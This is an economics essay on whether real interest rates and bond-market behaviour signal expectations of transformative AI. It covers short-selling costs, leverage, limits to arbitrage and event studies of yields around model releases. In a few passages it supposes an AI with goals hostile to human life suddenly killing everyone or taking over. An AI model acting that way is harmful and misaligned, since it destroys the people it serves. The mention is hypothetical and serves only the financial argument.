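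The inflation adjustment can substantially reduce a short seller's profit. In 2026 the US government sold the same inflation-protected bond twice, at a real yield of 2.473% in February and 2.973% in August, according to Tipswatch. Someone who shorted $10,000 of face value at the February yield would have received about $9,790. By August the price before inflation had fallen by almost 10%, as expected for a bond with a duration of 20 when its yield rises by half a point. But inflation had added 3% to the principal, so buying the bonds back would have cost $9,112, and the short seller would also have owed the bonds' owner about $120 in interest. The profit would have been about $560, or 5.7%, plus perhaps $200 of interest on the cash from the sale.

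Professional investors can avoid borrowing bonds by selling futures. The exchange requires a deposit, called margin, from both sides and moves money from the loser to the winner every day as the price changes. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example of two German government bond contracts priced at DM240,000 and DM245,000, with deposits of DM3,000 and DM3,500. Those deposits are less than 1.5% of the contracts' value, so in principle a trader could hold a position about seventy times as large as her deposit.

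The actively traded US futures are on ordinary Treasury bonds, so selling them is also a bet on inflation. In mid-2026 this made little difference. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) describes the ordinary thirty-year yield, which peaked at 5.27% that summer, as closely following the real yield.

For small investors, Chow and colleagues suggest funds that do the short selling for them. One fund holds a bet against Treasury bonds worth three times its value, with a duration of 18, so by the duration rule it would gain 162% if yields rose three points. A commenter on the post pointed out that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, and that the fund had lost about 85% of its value in the previous ten years. An investor who saw equal chances of gaining 162% and losing 80% would expect to gain 41% over ten years, or 3.5% a year. The annual return depends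 on how long the investor has to wait, and another commenter replied that yields could rise three points in a single year, which would make the bet extremely profitable.

### The cost of waiting

The margin on a futures position is small, but the investor needs much more than the margin. If real yields fall by two points before they rise, her $1 million position loses $400,000, and she must cover losses on the day they occur. To be sure of surviving such a fall, she has to keep $400,000 in reserve for as long as the bet is open. She can earn interest on the reserve by holding it in Treasury bills, but she can't also risk it on something else. The trade therefore ties up capital, even though no contract requires her to keep the reserve.

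Yields can move against an investor for decades. Tipswatch records a thirty-year TIPS auction at 3.465% in October 2001, and Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) gives a low of −0.44% in November 2021. By the duration rule, an investor who bet on higher real yields in 2001 and kept the position at a constant size would have lost 78% of that size over those twenty years, plus holding costs.

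Keynes described this problem in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. A patient buyer with no debts could accept the temporary loss. But if she had borrowed four fifths of the price, a fall to 20 would wipe out her own money, and she would lose the investment before it reached 30. Keynes therefore argued that an investor who means to ignore short-term price movements needs larger reserves and should borrow little or nothing. On this reasoning, Christiano's third and fourth premises are closely connected, because the long wait is a reason to use little leverage.

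Shleifer and Vishny (1990) argue in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms* that long-term assets must be more mispriced than short-term ones. Correcting a wrong price costs more when the price can stay wrong for a long time. Investors move their money to the highest return after costs until all opportunities pay equally well, so the mispricing of long-term assets must be large enough to compensate them for the longer wait.

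The TIPS trade gives an idea of how large the error could be. Suppose professional investors want 5% a year, on top of the 1.5% holding cost, before they will take the risk. With a duration of 20, a position earns 20% for each percentage point that yields rise. Yields then have to be wrong by about a third of a point for every year that the correction takes:

error = (5% + 1.5%) × years / 20.

An error of 0.33 points is enough to attract money if other investors will notice it within a year, but an error of up to 3.25 points can persist if they will take ten years. The 3.1 points that Cotra's timelines add to the thirty-year yield in Chow and colleagues' model are slightly below that limit, so informed investors could share Cotra's forecast and still have no strong reason to act on it in the bond market.

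Defenders of the 2023 post reply that this objection applies to every bet against a wrong price, since the investor always has to wait for others to agree. That is true, but the length of the wait matters a great deal. They also point to investors who are willing to wait, such as Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese company SoftBank, who raised $100 billion for a technology fund on the prediction that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But Son's fund bought stakes in companies that might grow many times over, whereas a correct bet against bonds pays about 60% in total.

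### Traders who depend on later traders

An investor who cannot wait until the event has to sell to someone who will pay more because they now share her view. In *Arbitrage Chains*, Dow and Gorton (1994) model traders who may have private information about a distant event but can hold a position only for a limited time. A trader with good news buys only if another informed trader will probably push up the price before she has to sell. That second trader needs a third to do the same, and so on until the event.

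Suppose each trader can hold a position for two years, and there is an 80% chance that another informed trader will arrive when she needs to sell. If the event is four years away, she depends on only one successor and has an 80% chance of being paid for her information. If it is twenty years away, she depends on nine in a row, and the chance is 13%. Dow and Gorton conclude that informed traders do not trade until the event is close enough, so before then the price does not reflect what they know.

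A critic of the 2023 post made the same point about AI. If real interest rates started to rise only five years before AGI, the market could be wrong for the preceding fifteen years and no one could profit from the error. A low thirty-year yield in 2026 would then be weak evidence of what informed investors expect for 2045. It would be better evidence of what they expect for the next few years, because a trader who expected AI to start changing the economy in 2028 would need few or no successors.

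A trader in a prediction market may have to deposit her whole stake and earn no interest on it until the question closes. Suppose she could earn 5% a year elsewhere and is certain that some event will not happen within ten years. A claim that pays $1 if she is right is worth only 61 cents to her today (1 / 1.05¹⁰). The market price could therefore imply a chance of up to 39% that the event will happen, and she would have no financial reason to correct it. For a question that closes in one year, the limit is about 5%.

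In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen examined a large set of prediction-market trades and found that prices were generally fairly accurate forecasts when a market was about to close. When a market still had a long time to run, contracts on unlikely events tended to be overpriced and those on likely events underpriced. Correcting the error was worthwhile only for traders who would accept a low return on their money.

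This is good evidence that locking up capital distorts prices, but a bond short is much less restrictive because the investor earns interest on her cash and can leave at any time. The bias would also work against part of Christiano's case. If transformative AI is unlikely, a market with this bias would overstate its probability, because the lock-up would deter the informed skeptics who ought to correct the price. Even with a lock-up, traders would have an incentive to correct a very large error. A trader who puts the chance at 60% when the market price implies 5% expects to multiply her money by twelve, which is 28% a year over ten years and almost 9% a year over thirty.

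### Clients and lenders

Most professional investors manage other people's money, so they could not wait ten years for a trade to pay off. In the 1997 paper, Shleifer and Vishny assume that clients can't judge a specialist's strategy and look only at recent results. If a wrong price moves further from the correct value, the specialist loses money, and some clients leave just as the opportunity improves.

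Their numerical example involves an asset that is too cheap, but the same reasoning applies to bonds that are too expensive. With the numbers scaled up, the asset is worth $100, and everybody will know this at the end of the third period. Pessimistic traders on their own would push the price down to $70. Specialists have $20 to invest, and spending all of it raises the price to $90. Then the pessimism deepens, and without the specialists the price would be $60.

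- If the specialists can always top their funds back up to $20, the price is $80.
- If they can't replace what they have lost, it is $77.10.
- If their clients also withdraw some money, so that a 10% loss shrinks the fund by 12%, it is $76.40. The specialists now own 21.4% of the asset instead of 22.2%, so they have been selling when it was cheapest.

In this example, the withdrawals themselves lower the price by less than a dollar, and losses that the specialists can't replace lower it by more. Worry about future losses also lowers the price. If the specialists think there is a 50% chance that the pessimism will deepen, they hold back some cash from the start, and the first price is $87.40 instead of $90.

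The AI trade would severely test clients' patience. If thirty-year real yields typically move by 0.75 percentage points in a year, a position with a duration of 20 has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 15%. With an expected yearly gain of 4.5% after costs, a fund manager who is entirely right about AI would still lose money in 38% of years and have a 30% chance of being behind after three years. Clients would see only a manager with an unusual theory and a loss. Keynes thought such a manager would get little mercy, since it is better for a reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

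Shleifer and Vishny describe a strategy with similar odds. Buying shares that were cheap relative to the companies' assets had beaten the S&P 500 in only about 60% of single years, but much more often over five-year periods. In 1990 and 1991, many funds using this strategy bought American bank shares as prices fell. Prices kept falling, clients left, and the funds had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds had closed by then. Their bet had gone badly for only a year or two, which is short compared with how long a bet on transformative AI might take to pay off.

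Contracts can reduce the problem. Some hedge funds forbid clients to withdraw for one to three years, and older funds with good reputations keep more of their clients after a loss. But Shleifer and Vishny argue that long restrictions are rare because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager. Lenders can also demand their money back before clients do. Inside a bank or a large fund, a manager's boss may close the position first.

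People who invest their own savings have no clients to lose. Christiano was apparently in this position, and so are many AI researchers. But it would take a great many of them, or a few very rich ones, to replace the professionals. Shleifer and Vishny similarly object to the idea that millions of small investors keep prices right, because most small investors lack the necessary knowledge.

### How much leverage helps

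Leverage could make up for there being few believers. Suppose believers have $100 billion and each sells long-term bonds worth twice their capital. A one-percentage-point rise in yields would cost private owners of US government debt about $680 billion, based on the figures in the 2023 post. The believers would gain $40 billion, or 6% of that loss. If each sold ten times their capital, they would gain $200 billion, or 29%, and would be a major force in the market.

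Shleifer and Vishny observe that extreme leverage and short selling are common in bond markets. They attribute this to specialists comparing bonds whose future payments are almost certain. If two nearly identical bonds have a duration of 20 and yields that differ by 0.02 percentage points, buying one and selling the other earns only 0.4%. The trader needs a lot of leverage to make this worthwhile, and can use it fairly safely because most news affects both bonds equally. A bet that all long-term yields will rise doesn't have this protection.

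An investor with tenfold leverage loses her whole stake if yields fall by half a point (10 × 20 × 0.5% = 100%). ConvexTrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) shows the thirty-year real yield falling from 2.63% to 2.43% during February 2026, which would have cost her 40% of her capital in a month. The yield reached 2.78% four weeks later, but an investor who had already run out of money would not have benefited. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points, which would have meant an 18% loss at the same leverage.

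There is a standard way to calculate how much leverage makes wealth grow fastest. Let m be the expected yearly gain on a position equal to the investor's capital, s its volatility, and f the size of the position as a multiple of her capital. If she keeps adjusting the position so that f stays the same, the bet adds about

fm − ½f²s²

to the yearly growth of her wealth. The second term is the cost of ups and downs. Somebody who loses 50% and then gains 50% has only 75% of what she started with, and this cost rises with the square of the leverage. Growth is fastest when f = m/s², and the bet then adds m²/(2s²).

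Before costs, m is 6% and s is 15%, so the investor's best position is 2.7 times her capital and adds 8% a year. After costs, m is 4.5%, and the best position is twice her capital and adds only 4.5% a year. At ten times her capital, the formula gives −52% even before costs, which means she would typically lose about 40% of her money each year despite being right about where yields were going.

The best position depends heavily on how quickly other investors change their minds. In every row of the table, yields eventually rise by three points.

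| Years until yields have risen by 3 points | Expected gain a year, after costs | Best position (multiple of capital) | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5% | 4.7 | 24.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.0 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.1% |

A limit on leverage doesn't constrain an investor who expects to wait twenty years, because she doesn't want any leverage. Nor does it constrain an investor who expects a ten-year wait but has doubts. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that yields will rise by three points and a 50% chance that they will stay the same, her expected gain after costs is 1.5% a year, and her best position is again about two thirds of her capital.

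Even the confident investor in the ten-year case loses little by not borrowing. A position equal to her capital adds 3.4% a year, three quarters of what the best position adds. The best position also gives her about a 30% chance of losing half her capital at some point in the ten years, before counting the interest she earns on her capital, so many people would choose the smaller position.

Informed investors would therefore probably sell only one or two dollars of bonds for each dollar they own, as the fourth premise holds, but the premise seems wrong about the reason. They would limit their sales because a larger bet is reckless when the correction is slow and uncertain, and they would do so even if every restriction on borrowing were removed.

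### Buying AI shares instead

An investor who expects transformative AI can also make other bets. Several commenters on the 2023 post thought shares in AI and computer chip companies were a better use of limited capital than a bet against bonds. Whether they were right depends on how much more the investor expects the shares to earn than cash.

Suppose she expects AI shares to earn 15% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 35%. Without leverage, the shares add 8.9% a year to the growth of her wealth, compared with 3.4% for the bond position after costs. With the best leverage for each bet, the shares add 9.2% and the bond position adds 4.5%. If she expects the shares to earn only 10% more than cash, they add 3.9% without leverage and 4.1% with the best leverage, so the two bets are about equally good.

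An investor who expects transformative AI could in theory both buy shares and bet against bonds, using her shares as collateral for bond futures. But shares may fall on the same day that the exchange demands more money for the bond position, and an investor with a limited tolerance for risk will take most of it where she expects the highest return. If believers mostly buy shares, their opinion will affect share prices long before it affects bond prices. We could then infer little from low bond yields about how many believers there are.

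### The trade from 2022 to 2026

Anyone who followed Chow and colleagues' suggestion at the start of 2023 has done well. The thirty-year real yield rose 1.37 points in about three years and eight months, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.97% at the August 2026 auction. That is a little faster than the 0.3 points a year in the worked example. A short position gained about 25%, slightly less than the 27% estimated by the duration rule.

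The holding costs are harder to estimate. For much of the period, short-term interest rates were high enough that interest on the cash from the sale covered most of the interest and inflation the short seller owed. If the net cost was 0.5% to 2% a year, it reduced the gain by two to seven percentage points. That leaves a gain of roughly 18% to 23%, or 5% to 6% a year, on top of the interest on the investor's own capital. A position twice the size of her capital would have earned about double.

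The profit doesn't show that she was right about AI. Tipswatch attributes the rise in 2026 mostly to an inflation shock from the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by governments and companies, and Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models. An investor who sold the same bonds for any other reason, such as expecting larger government deficits, made the same profit, so her clients can't tell from the result which theory was correct.

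Even a bond trade that pays off early provides limited feedback, because the profit also gives more influence to people who made the trade but think transformative AI is nonsense.

### People who already own bonds

Investors can also push up yields without selling short. Someone who already owns thirty-year bonds can sell them and buy Treasury bills, which the government repays within a year. She doesn't need to borrow anything or keep a reserve, and no exchange will ask her for money if the bonds she sold rise in price. She gives up only the difference between the long-term and short-term yields. Chow and colleagues mention this alternative in passing, calling it going "underweight" in government debt.

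*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between interest rates rising because many people decide to save less for retirement and rising because a few well-informed investors make very large bets. Limits on how long investors can wait and how much they can borrow obstruct only the large bets. If pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers came to expect transformative AI, they could raise long-term yields a long way without leverage. But their views are close to the broad consensus, so this route supports Christiano's conclusion.

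The third premise, that capital is tied up for years, holds as a claim about returns. An investor can exit the trade at any time, but she earns nothing for being right until other people agree with her, and a wait of ten years or more makes even a three-point error barely worth correcting. The fourth premise, that leverage is limited, holds only because such a long wait makes high leverage dangerous, however much the market allows.

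Neither premise applies to an investor who expects others to be convinced soon. If she thought yields would rise by three percentage points within two years, she would expect to earn almost 30% a year after costs without borrowing. Large funds would find that attractive, and their clients might stay invested long enough to receive it. Low yields are therefore fair evidence that few well-funded investors expect the rest of the market to accept that transformative AI is coming within a year or two. They are much weaker evidence about what those investors privately expect for the 2040s.

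## Bets whose winnings may be worthless

Christiano's premises concern how long an investor has to wait for her winnings, while a separate argument concerns what those winnings will be worth. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, grants for the sake of argument that transformative AI will leave investors either dead or so rich that extra money hardly matters. A bet that pays only once the AI has arrived is then pointless. Chow and colleagues use the same assumption to show that interest rates ought to rise. If Jakob is right, that assumption is also why informed investors won't push rates up.

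### The machine that pays too late

Jakob uses backward induction, which means reasoning from the last step back to the present. For example, a machine might take in $1 and later pay out $100, plus fair compensation for the delay. If everybody knows that it will pay, it is worth $99 today, even if nobody knows the date, because patient investors will compete to own it.

Now suppose that the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives.

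1. The person who owns it on the last day before the AI arrives will receive $100 that she has no use for, so the machine is worth almost nothing to her.
2. An investor who could buy it a day earlier knows this, and won't pay for something she can neither use nor sell.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The machine is worth nothing today, and anyone who pays for it is hoping to find a buyer who hasn't thought it through.

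The event being close doesn't help, because Jakob's last owner gets nothing of value, whereas the last trader in Dow and Gorton's chains collects in full.

However, the machine is more like a thirty-year bond than a bet against one. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, the bond will repay its principal in money that nobody needs. An investor who expects this should sell her bonds now, to someone who disagrees, and spend the proceeds. A short seller can't spend hers, because she has to leave them as collateral. She gains only if bond prices fall while she can still use the money.

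### Waiting for other people to notice

For that to happen, Jakob argues, most consumers have to realize that transformative AI is near while the winner still has time to enjoy the money. They also have to decide that they need less savings, though they might decide they need more if they expect to lose their jobs. The short seller is therefore betting on public opinion. Jakob likens interest rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the United States and the European Union, rather than of the best-informed investors.

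In the earlier example, the short seller gains about 60% if yields rise by three percentage points. If the chance that this happens in time is 10%, her expected gain over a ten-year wait is 6%, or 0.6% a year. If the chance is 50%, her expected gain is 30%, or 3% a year. Because holding the position costs 1.5% a year, she needs a 25% chance to break even.

Her chance depends on how quickly the market is likely to wake up compared with how quickly the AI is likely to arrive. Suppose that in any year there is a probability a that the market wakes up and a probability b that transformative AI arrives first. The chance that the market wakes up in time is then

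a / (a + b).

Somebody who puts the chance that the market reprices before the AI arrives at 10% must think the AI's arrival is nine times as likely as repricing in any given year. If the yearly chance of repricing (a) is 10% and the yearly chance of the AI arriving (b) is 5%, the chance that repricing comes first is two in three, and the bet earns an expected 6% a year before costs (10% × 60%) for as long as it lasts.

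That yearly figure doesn't depend on b. If the AI arrives early, the bet ends early, but the money in the investor's savings account also becomes worthless the same day. The prospect of worthless winnings is therefore a good reason for her to save less, but a much weaker reason to avoid putting what she does save into this bet.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and opinion can shift gradually, rather than all at once just before the end as the story of the machine suggests. By the shortcut, if investors come to see a 26% chance of riches or extinction within thirty years, yields rise by one percentage point and the short seller gains 20%, even if nobody believes that the AI is imminent.

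At least one prominent believer expects such a shift. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin recalled that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose AI-focused hedge fund had about $1.5 billion, expects rates to rise as bond traders start to take transformative AI seriously. But Halperin also said that investment banks and consultancies had, on average, hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts, so most of the financial industry was not yet taking it seriously.

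### If nobody notices until the AI arrives

In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that the market might never correct itself if an AI with goals hostile to human life killed everyone overnight. But they reply that an investor who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that the takeover will be sudden and that the forces pushing markets toward efficiency are weak.

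The second belief is easier to hold than they suggest. Those forces are investors trading for profit, and Jakob's claim is that the profit is missing. The takeover also only has to happen faster than bond investors change their minds, not overnight.

But Chow and colleagues are right that the objection depends on a sudden catastrophe, because the backward induction fails if transformative AI brings the kind of growth they assume. In an economy growing by 30% a year, people are less than 0.1% richer one day after the AI arrives and 30% richer after a year. With σ at 1, an extra dollar at the end of that year is still worth 77% as much to them as it was before the AI arrived, so the machine's $100 is well worth having.

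The short seller would also win her bet by then, even if nobody had foreseen the boom. Once the economy was growing 30% a year and people expected that to last, the Ramsey rule would give a real interest rate of about 31%. The price of a thirty-year inflation-protected bond paying 3% interest would fall from $100 to about $10. She would gain about 90% of the value of her position while money still mattered. Other investors who knew this would have a reason to bet earlier.

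The backward induction is therefore strong only if AI kills everyone without warning or makes everyone rich almost at once. Under Cotra's timelines, the risk of extinction accounts for only about a third of a percentage point of the 3.1-point rise in the thirty-year yield, and investors would have some incentive to correct the rest. Jakob's argument applies almost in full for someone who thinks sudden extinction is by far the most likely outcome.

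### Whether money keeps its value

Even in a boom, the winner must be able to collect her money and keep it. Carl Shulman wrote in a comment under Jakob's essay that many investors who expect transformative AI soon are betting on it, because they see a fair chance that ownership will still count afterwards. For instance, a coalition of governments that wanted to build AGI would get there sooner and more safely with more computing power and talent, so it would have a reason to make credible promises to pay suppliers. Some of these investors also want money to give away. Shulman added that investors who expect transformative AI soon mostly buy AI shares, which they expect to earn more than a bet on interest rates, and that they like cheap thirty-year mortgages.

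This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns people who hold the belief, and it suggests that they stay out of the bond market for reasons other than fear of worthless winnings. Jakob agreed with Shulman and explained that the essay had adopted Chow and colleagues' assumption only to show that their conclusion did not follow from it.

In the same thread, Caleb Maresca objected that a person with a trillion dollars might still want a quadrillion, for the prestige, the political power or a private galaxy. In that case the induction runs in the opposite direction. If traders know that consumers will start spending one day before transformative AI arrives, they sell bonds two days before. Others who foresee this sell three days before, and so on, until rates rise today. Jakob answered that this objection undermines the original argument for higher rates, because people have no reason to stop saving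 if extra money stays valuable.

The dilemma is less severe if money keeps part of its value. Let v be the fraction of its old value that an extra dollar keeps after transformative AI. The shortcut then becomes

−ln(1 − p(1 − v))/T.

If there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within thirty years and v is 0.3, the yield rises by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if money becomes worthless. People still have a reason to save less, though a weaker one than if money became worthless. A bettor also still has some reason to want her winnings, though they would keep only part of their value.

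If v is 1 or more, this channel no longer raises rates. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thought AI could make extra money more valuable than it is now by letting people buy longer lives. Another replied that this depends on how much the extra years cost.

Rates might rise even then. In Maresca's 2025 model, households race to accumulate capital, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race, even though everybody saves more. So Jakob's dilemma doesn't necessarily hold. But every household in that model already believes that transformative AI may be coming, which is the broad recognition that Jakob says is needed for rates to rise.

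### Borrowing to spend now

A believer can also borrow at today's interest rates and spend the money before transformative AI arrives. Chow and colleagues point out that this doesn't depend on the market ever correcting itself, so it works even if a takeover is sudden. Somebody who takes out a thirty-year mortgage of $100,000 at 6% will have paid about $72,000 after ten years and will still owe about $84,000. If the AI arrives at that point, the remaining debt no longer matters to her, but otherwise she has to keep paying.

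People who borrow more or save less push up interest rates directly, but each person will do this only to a limited extent. Suppose a woman has $2 million to spend over the next forty years, which is $50,000 a year if spread evenly, and thinks there is a 50% chance that money will stop mattering after ten years. If she has logarithmic utility and we ignore interest, she should spend twice as much in each of the first ten years as in each later year, because later spending has only a 50% chance of doing her any good. She would spend $80,000 a year at first and $40,000 a year afterwards. Her belief therefore reduces her saving by $30,000 a year for ten years.

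Only a great many people like her could change interest rates noticeably. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, and Jakob estimates that the world saves between a quarter and a third of its output. If ten million people each saved $30,000 less, global saving would fall by $300 billion, or about 1%.

How far rates would then rise is uncertain. If saving must fall by 1% of world output for rates to rise by one percentage point, a one-point rise takes about 33 million such people and a three-point rise takes 100 million. The assumption is a guess, and the true number could easily be half or double that. Jakob estimates that something like tens of millions of people would have to change their behavior before rates moved.

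A few rich believers can't replace them. By the same rule, an investor with a thousand times the woman's wealth would spend an extra $30 million a year, so it would take more than 30,000 such investors to raise rates by one percentage point. Philanthropists can usefully spend more than anyone can consume, but an extra $10 billion a year would be less than 0.05% of world saving.

Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper reviews some models in which people can't borrow freely and the interest rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. If believers start spending, that person is probably someone who expects life to continue as normal.

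There is some evidence that ordinary people save less when they fear an early death. The same paper cites an American survey in which people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after researchers controlled for economic circumstances, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk. In a comparison of 19 developed countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war more likely. Both findings are correlations, and the second covers very few countries.

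Savers are unlikely to get expert help with this decision. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion piece to the 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, observed that clients pay fund managers to choose the right shares, not to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and then advise them to spend their money.

Companies are different because a few executives who believe in AI can have their company borrow far more than they could ever spend on themselves, and lenders need only believe that the company will repay. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said that technology companies' borrowing for data centers was probably already pushing up interest rates. Spending $27 billion in a year reduces the savings available to other borrowers by as much as 900,000 people like the woman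 in the example would by saving less.

Jakob therefore goes too far in claiming that interest rates can carry information about AI timelines only if a very broad group of people decides to save less. But a company would build the same data centers if it expected AI to be merely a good business. Its borrowing is evidence that its executives expect strong demand for AI, but only weak evidence that they expect AI to transform the economy.

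## How bond yields have moved on AI news

We can tell little from the level of interest rates about why lenders want a higher rate, so economists have also used event studies, which measure how yields change around the dates of AI news. A single change could have any cause, but if yields keep moving the same way around AI news, bond traders are probably reacting to AI. Under the model of Chow and colleagues, yields should rise when a new AI system turns out better than expected, but in most of the research so far, they fall.

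### Thirty release dates

The most detailed study is the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. US government bond yields fell on average over the period from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities.

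The releases came so close together that their windows overlap, which makes a simple average hard to trust. February 25, 2025, for instance, was about a week after the release of Grok 3, a day after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two days before GPT-4.5. Thirty windows of 31 trading days add up to 930 days, but there were only about 760 trading days between the first release and the last.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the releases near it. The regression estimates how much yields typically change on each day from fifteen trading days before a release to fifteen days after. The sum of these 31 estimates is the effect of a typical release. This method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighboring releases add up. They also run the regression with thirty days on either side.

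Yields move a great deal for other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi use a permutation test to estimate how often chance would produce such a fall. They replace the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeat the regression 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The test assumes that release dates are random within a year, which would be false if one laboratory's release prompted another's.

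The time-shift test allows for such patterns. It keeps the real release dates but slides the history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days, so each release is matched with yields from the wrong dates. Because the test needs yields from long after each release, Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out releases after July 7, 2025.

| p-values for the change in yields | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
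|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ordinary bonds | below 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Ten-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Thirty-year ordinary bonds | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| All bonds, corrected | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| All bonds, corrected, "faster" releases only | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| All bonds, corrected, "slower" releases only | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

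The corrected rows account for the few unusual results that anyone testing many bonds will find by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and only one of the four corrected results for all releases together meets that threshold. To adjust for the choice between two windows, Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of each test's two corrected p-values, which gives 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time shift. The evidence for the releases as a whole is therefore only suggestive.

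Dropping any single date leaves the results much the same, even the date of GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. In another check, they drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or other scheduled events. The fall in long-maturity yields around the "faster" releases remained significant in both checks.

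### Good news and less good news

Because a new model can disappoint as well as impress, Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and to a later date around the other 13, which they call "slower".

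Yields fell significantly only around the "faster" releases. Doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.06 for the time shift, which is much stronger evidence than for all releases together. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved further toward the present, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). With a window of thirty days on either side, the correlation drops to 0.22 and is no longer significant.

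Yields did not rise around the "slower" releases, although bad news should raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were less good news rather than bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 1.3 percentage points around a "faster" release and still rose by 0.5 points around a "slower" one.

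Andrews and Farboodi then use a model that treats the economy as one household to work out what change in investors' beliefs would explain the fall in yields. Changes in uncertainty explain almost none of it. The remaining explanations are that investors expected slower growth or saw a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either riches or extinction, that would make money worthless. With σ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability.

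Neither total plausibly describes what investors thought. A yearly probability can only fall by 2.93 points if it starts at least that high, which would mean a chance of about 60% over thirty years, close to Cotra's timelines. Hardly any bond trader held that view in November 2022. Expected growth would have fallen from around 1.8% to almost nothing, yet the economists and AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey expected about 2.5%. Investors might have revised their beliefs back up between releases, but it would be odd for them to lower their expectations when new models came out and raise them in response to everything else about AI.

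Andrews and Farboodi call these magnitudes large and consider other explanations, including Maresca's and Caballero's, in which good news about AI can increase the demand for bonds. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The evidence supports the weaker claim that some investors buy bonds when AI progresses. Someone who expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone would sell bonds, as Christiano did. If such people do trade when new models are released, other investors' buying outweighs their selling.

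### Falls that begin before the release

Yields start to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a model comes out. One possible reason is that some people get early access to the model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes in the United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. If yields fall early because testers, or people they talked to, trade on what the testers saw, then a small informed group is moving the price of government bonds. Christiano thinks such a group cannot do that.

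But seven days is only about five trading days, so access like METR's would come too late to explain the start of the fall. The companies' employees know earlier, but they could probably profit more from technology shares than from bonds. Andrews and Farboodi find no comparable pattern in Nvidia's share price or in the S&P 500. Trading volume in government bonds doesn't change noticeably around releases either, though prices can move without much trading.

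Investors may also anticipate releases from public rumors. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket began to expect GPT-5 four days before it appeared, and that information about its quality had been leaking for months. However, investors who expect a release also have some idea how good the model will be, so yields should react only to the difference between its actual and expected quality. For yields to fall repeatedly, AI progress must keep surprising bond traders in the same direction. This is plausible, since most forecasters underestimated AI progress. But repeated surprises fit a slow-moving consensus better than they fit informed investors, who should have learned from the first few.

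The fall in yields could still be due to chance, because it is small compared with ordinary movements. Ten-year real yields typically move by about 6 basis points a day, or about 33 over 31 trading days (6 × √31). In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That rise is almost three times the average change that Andrews and Farboodi are trying to detect. Their result can be tested on releases since December 2025, where the fall should disappear if it was due to chance.

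### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in the main study are closed, meaning the company does not release the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Anyone can download an open model, such as Meta's Llama, and run or modify it. Björkegren repeats the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

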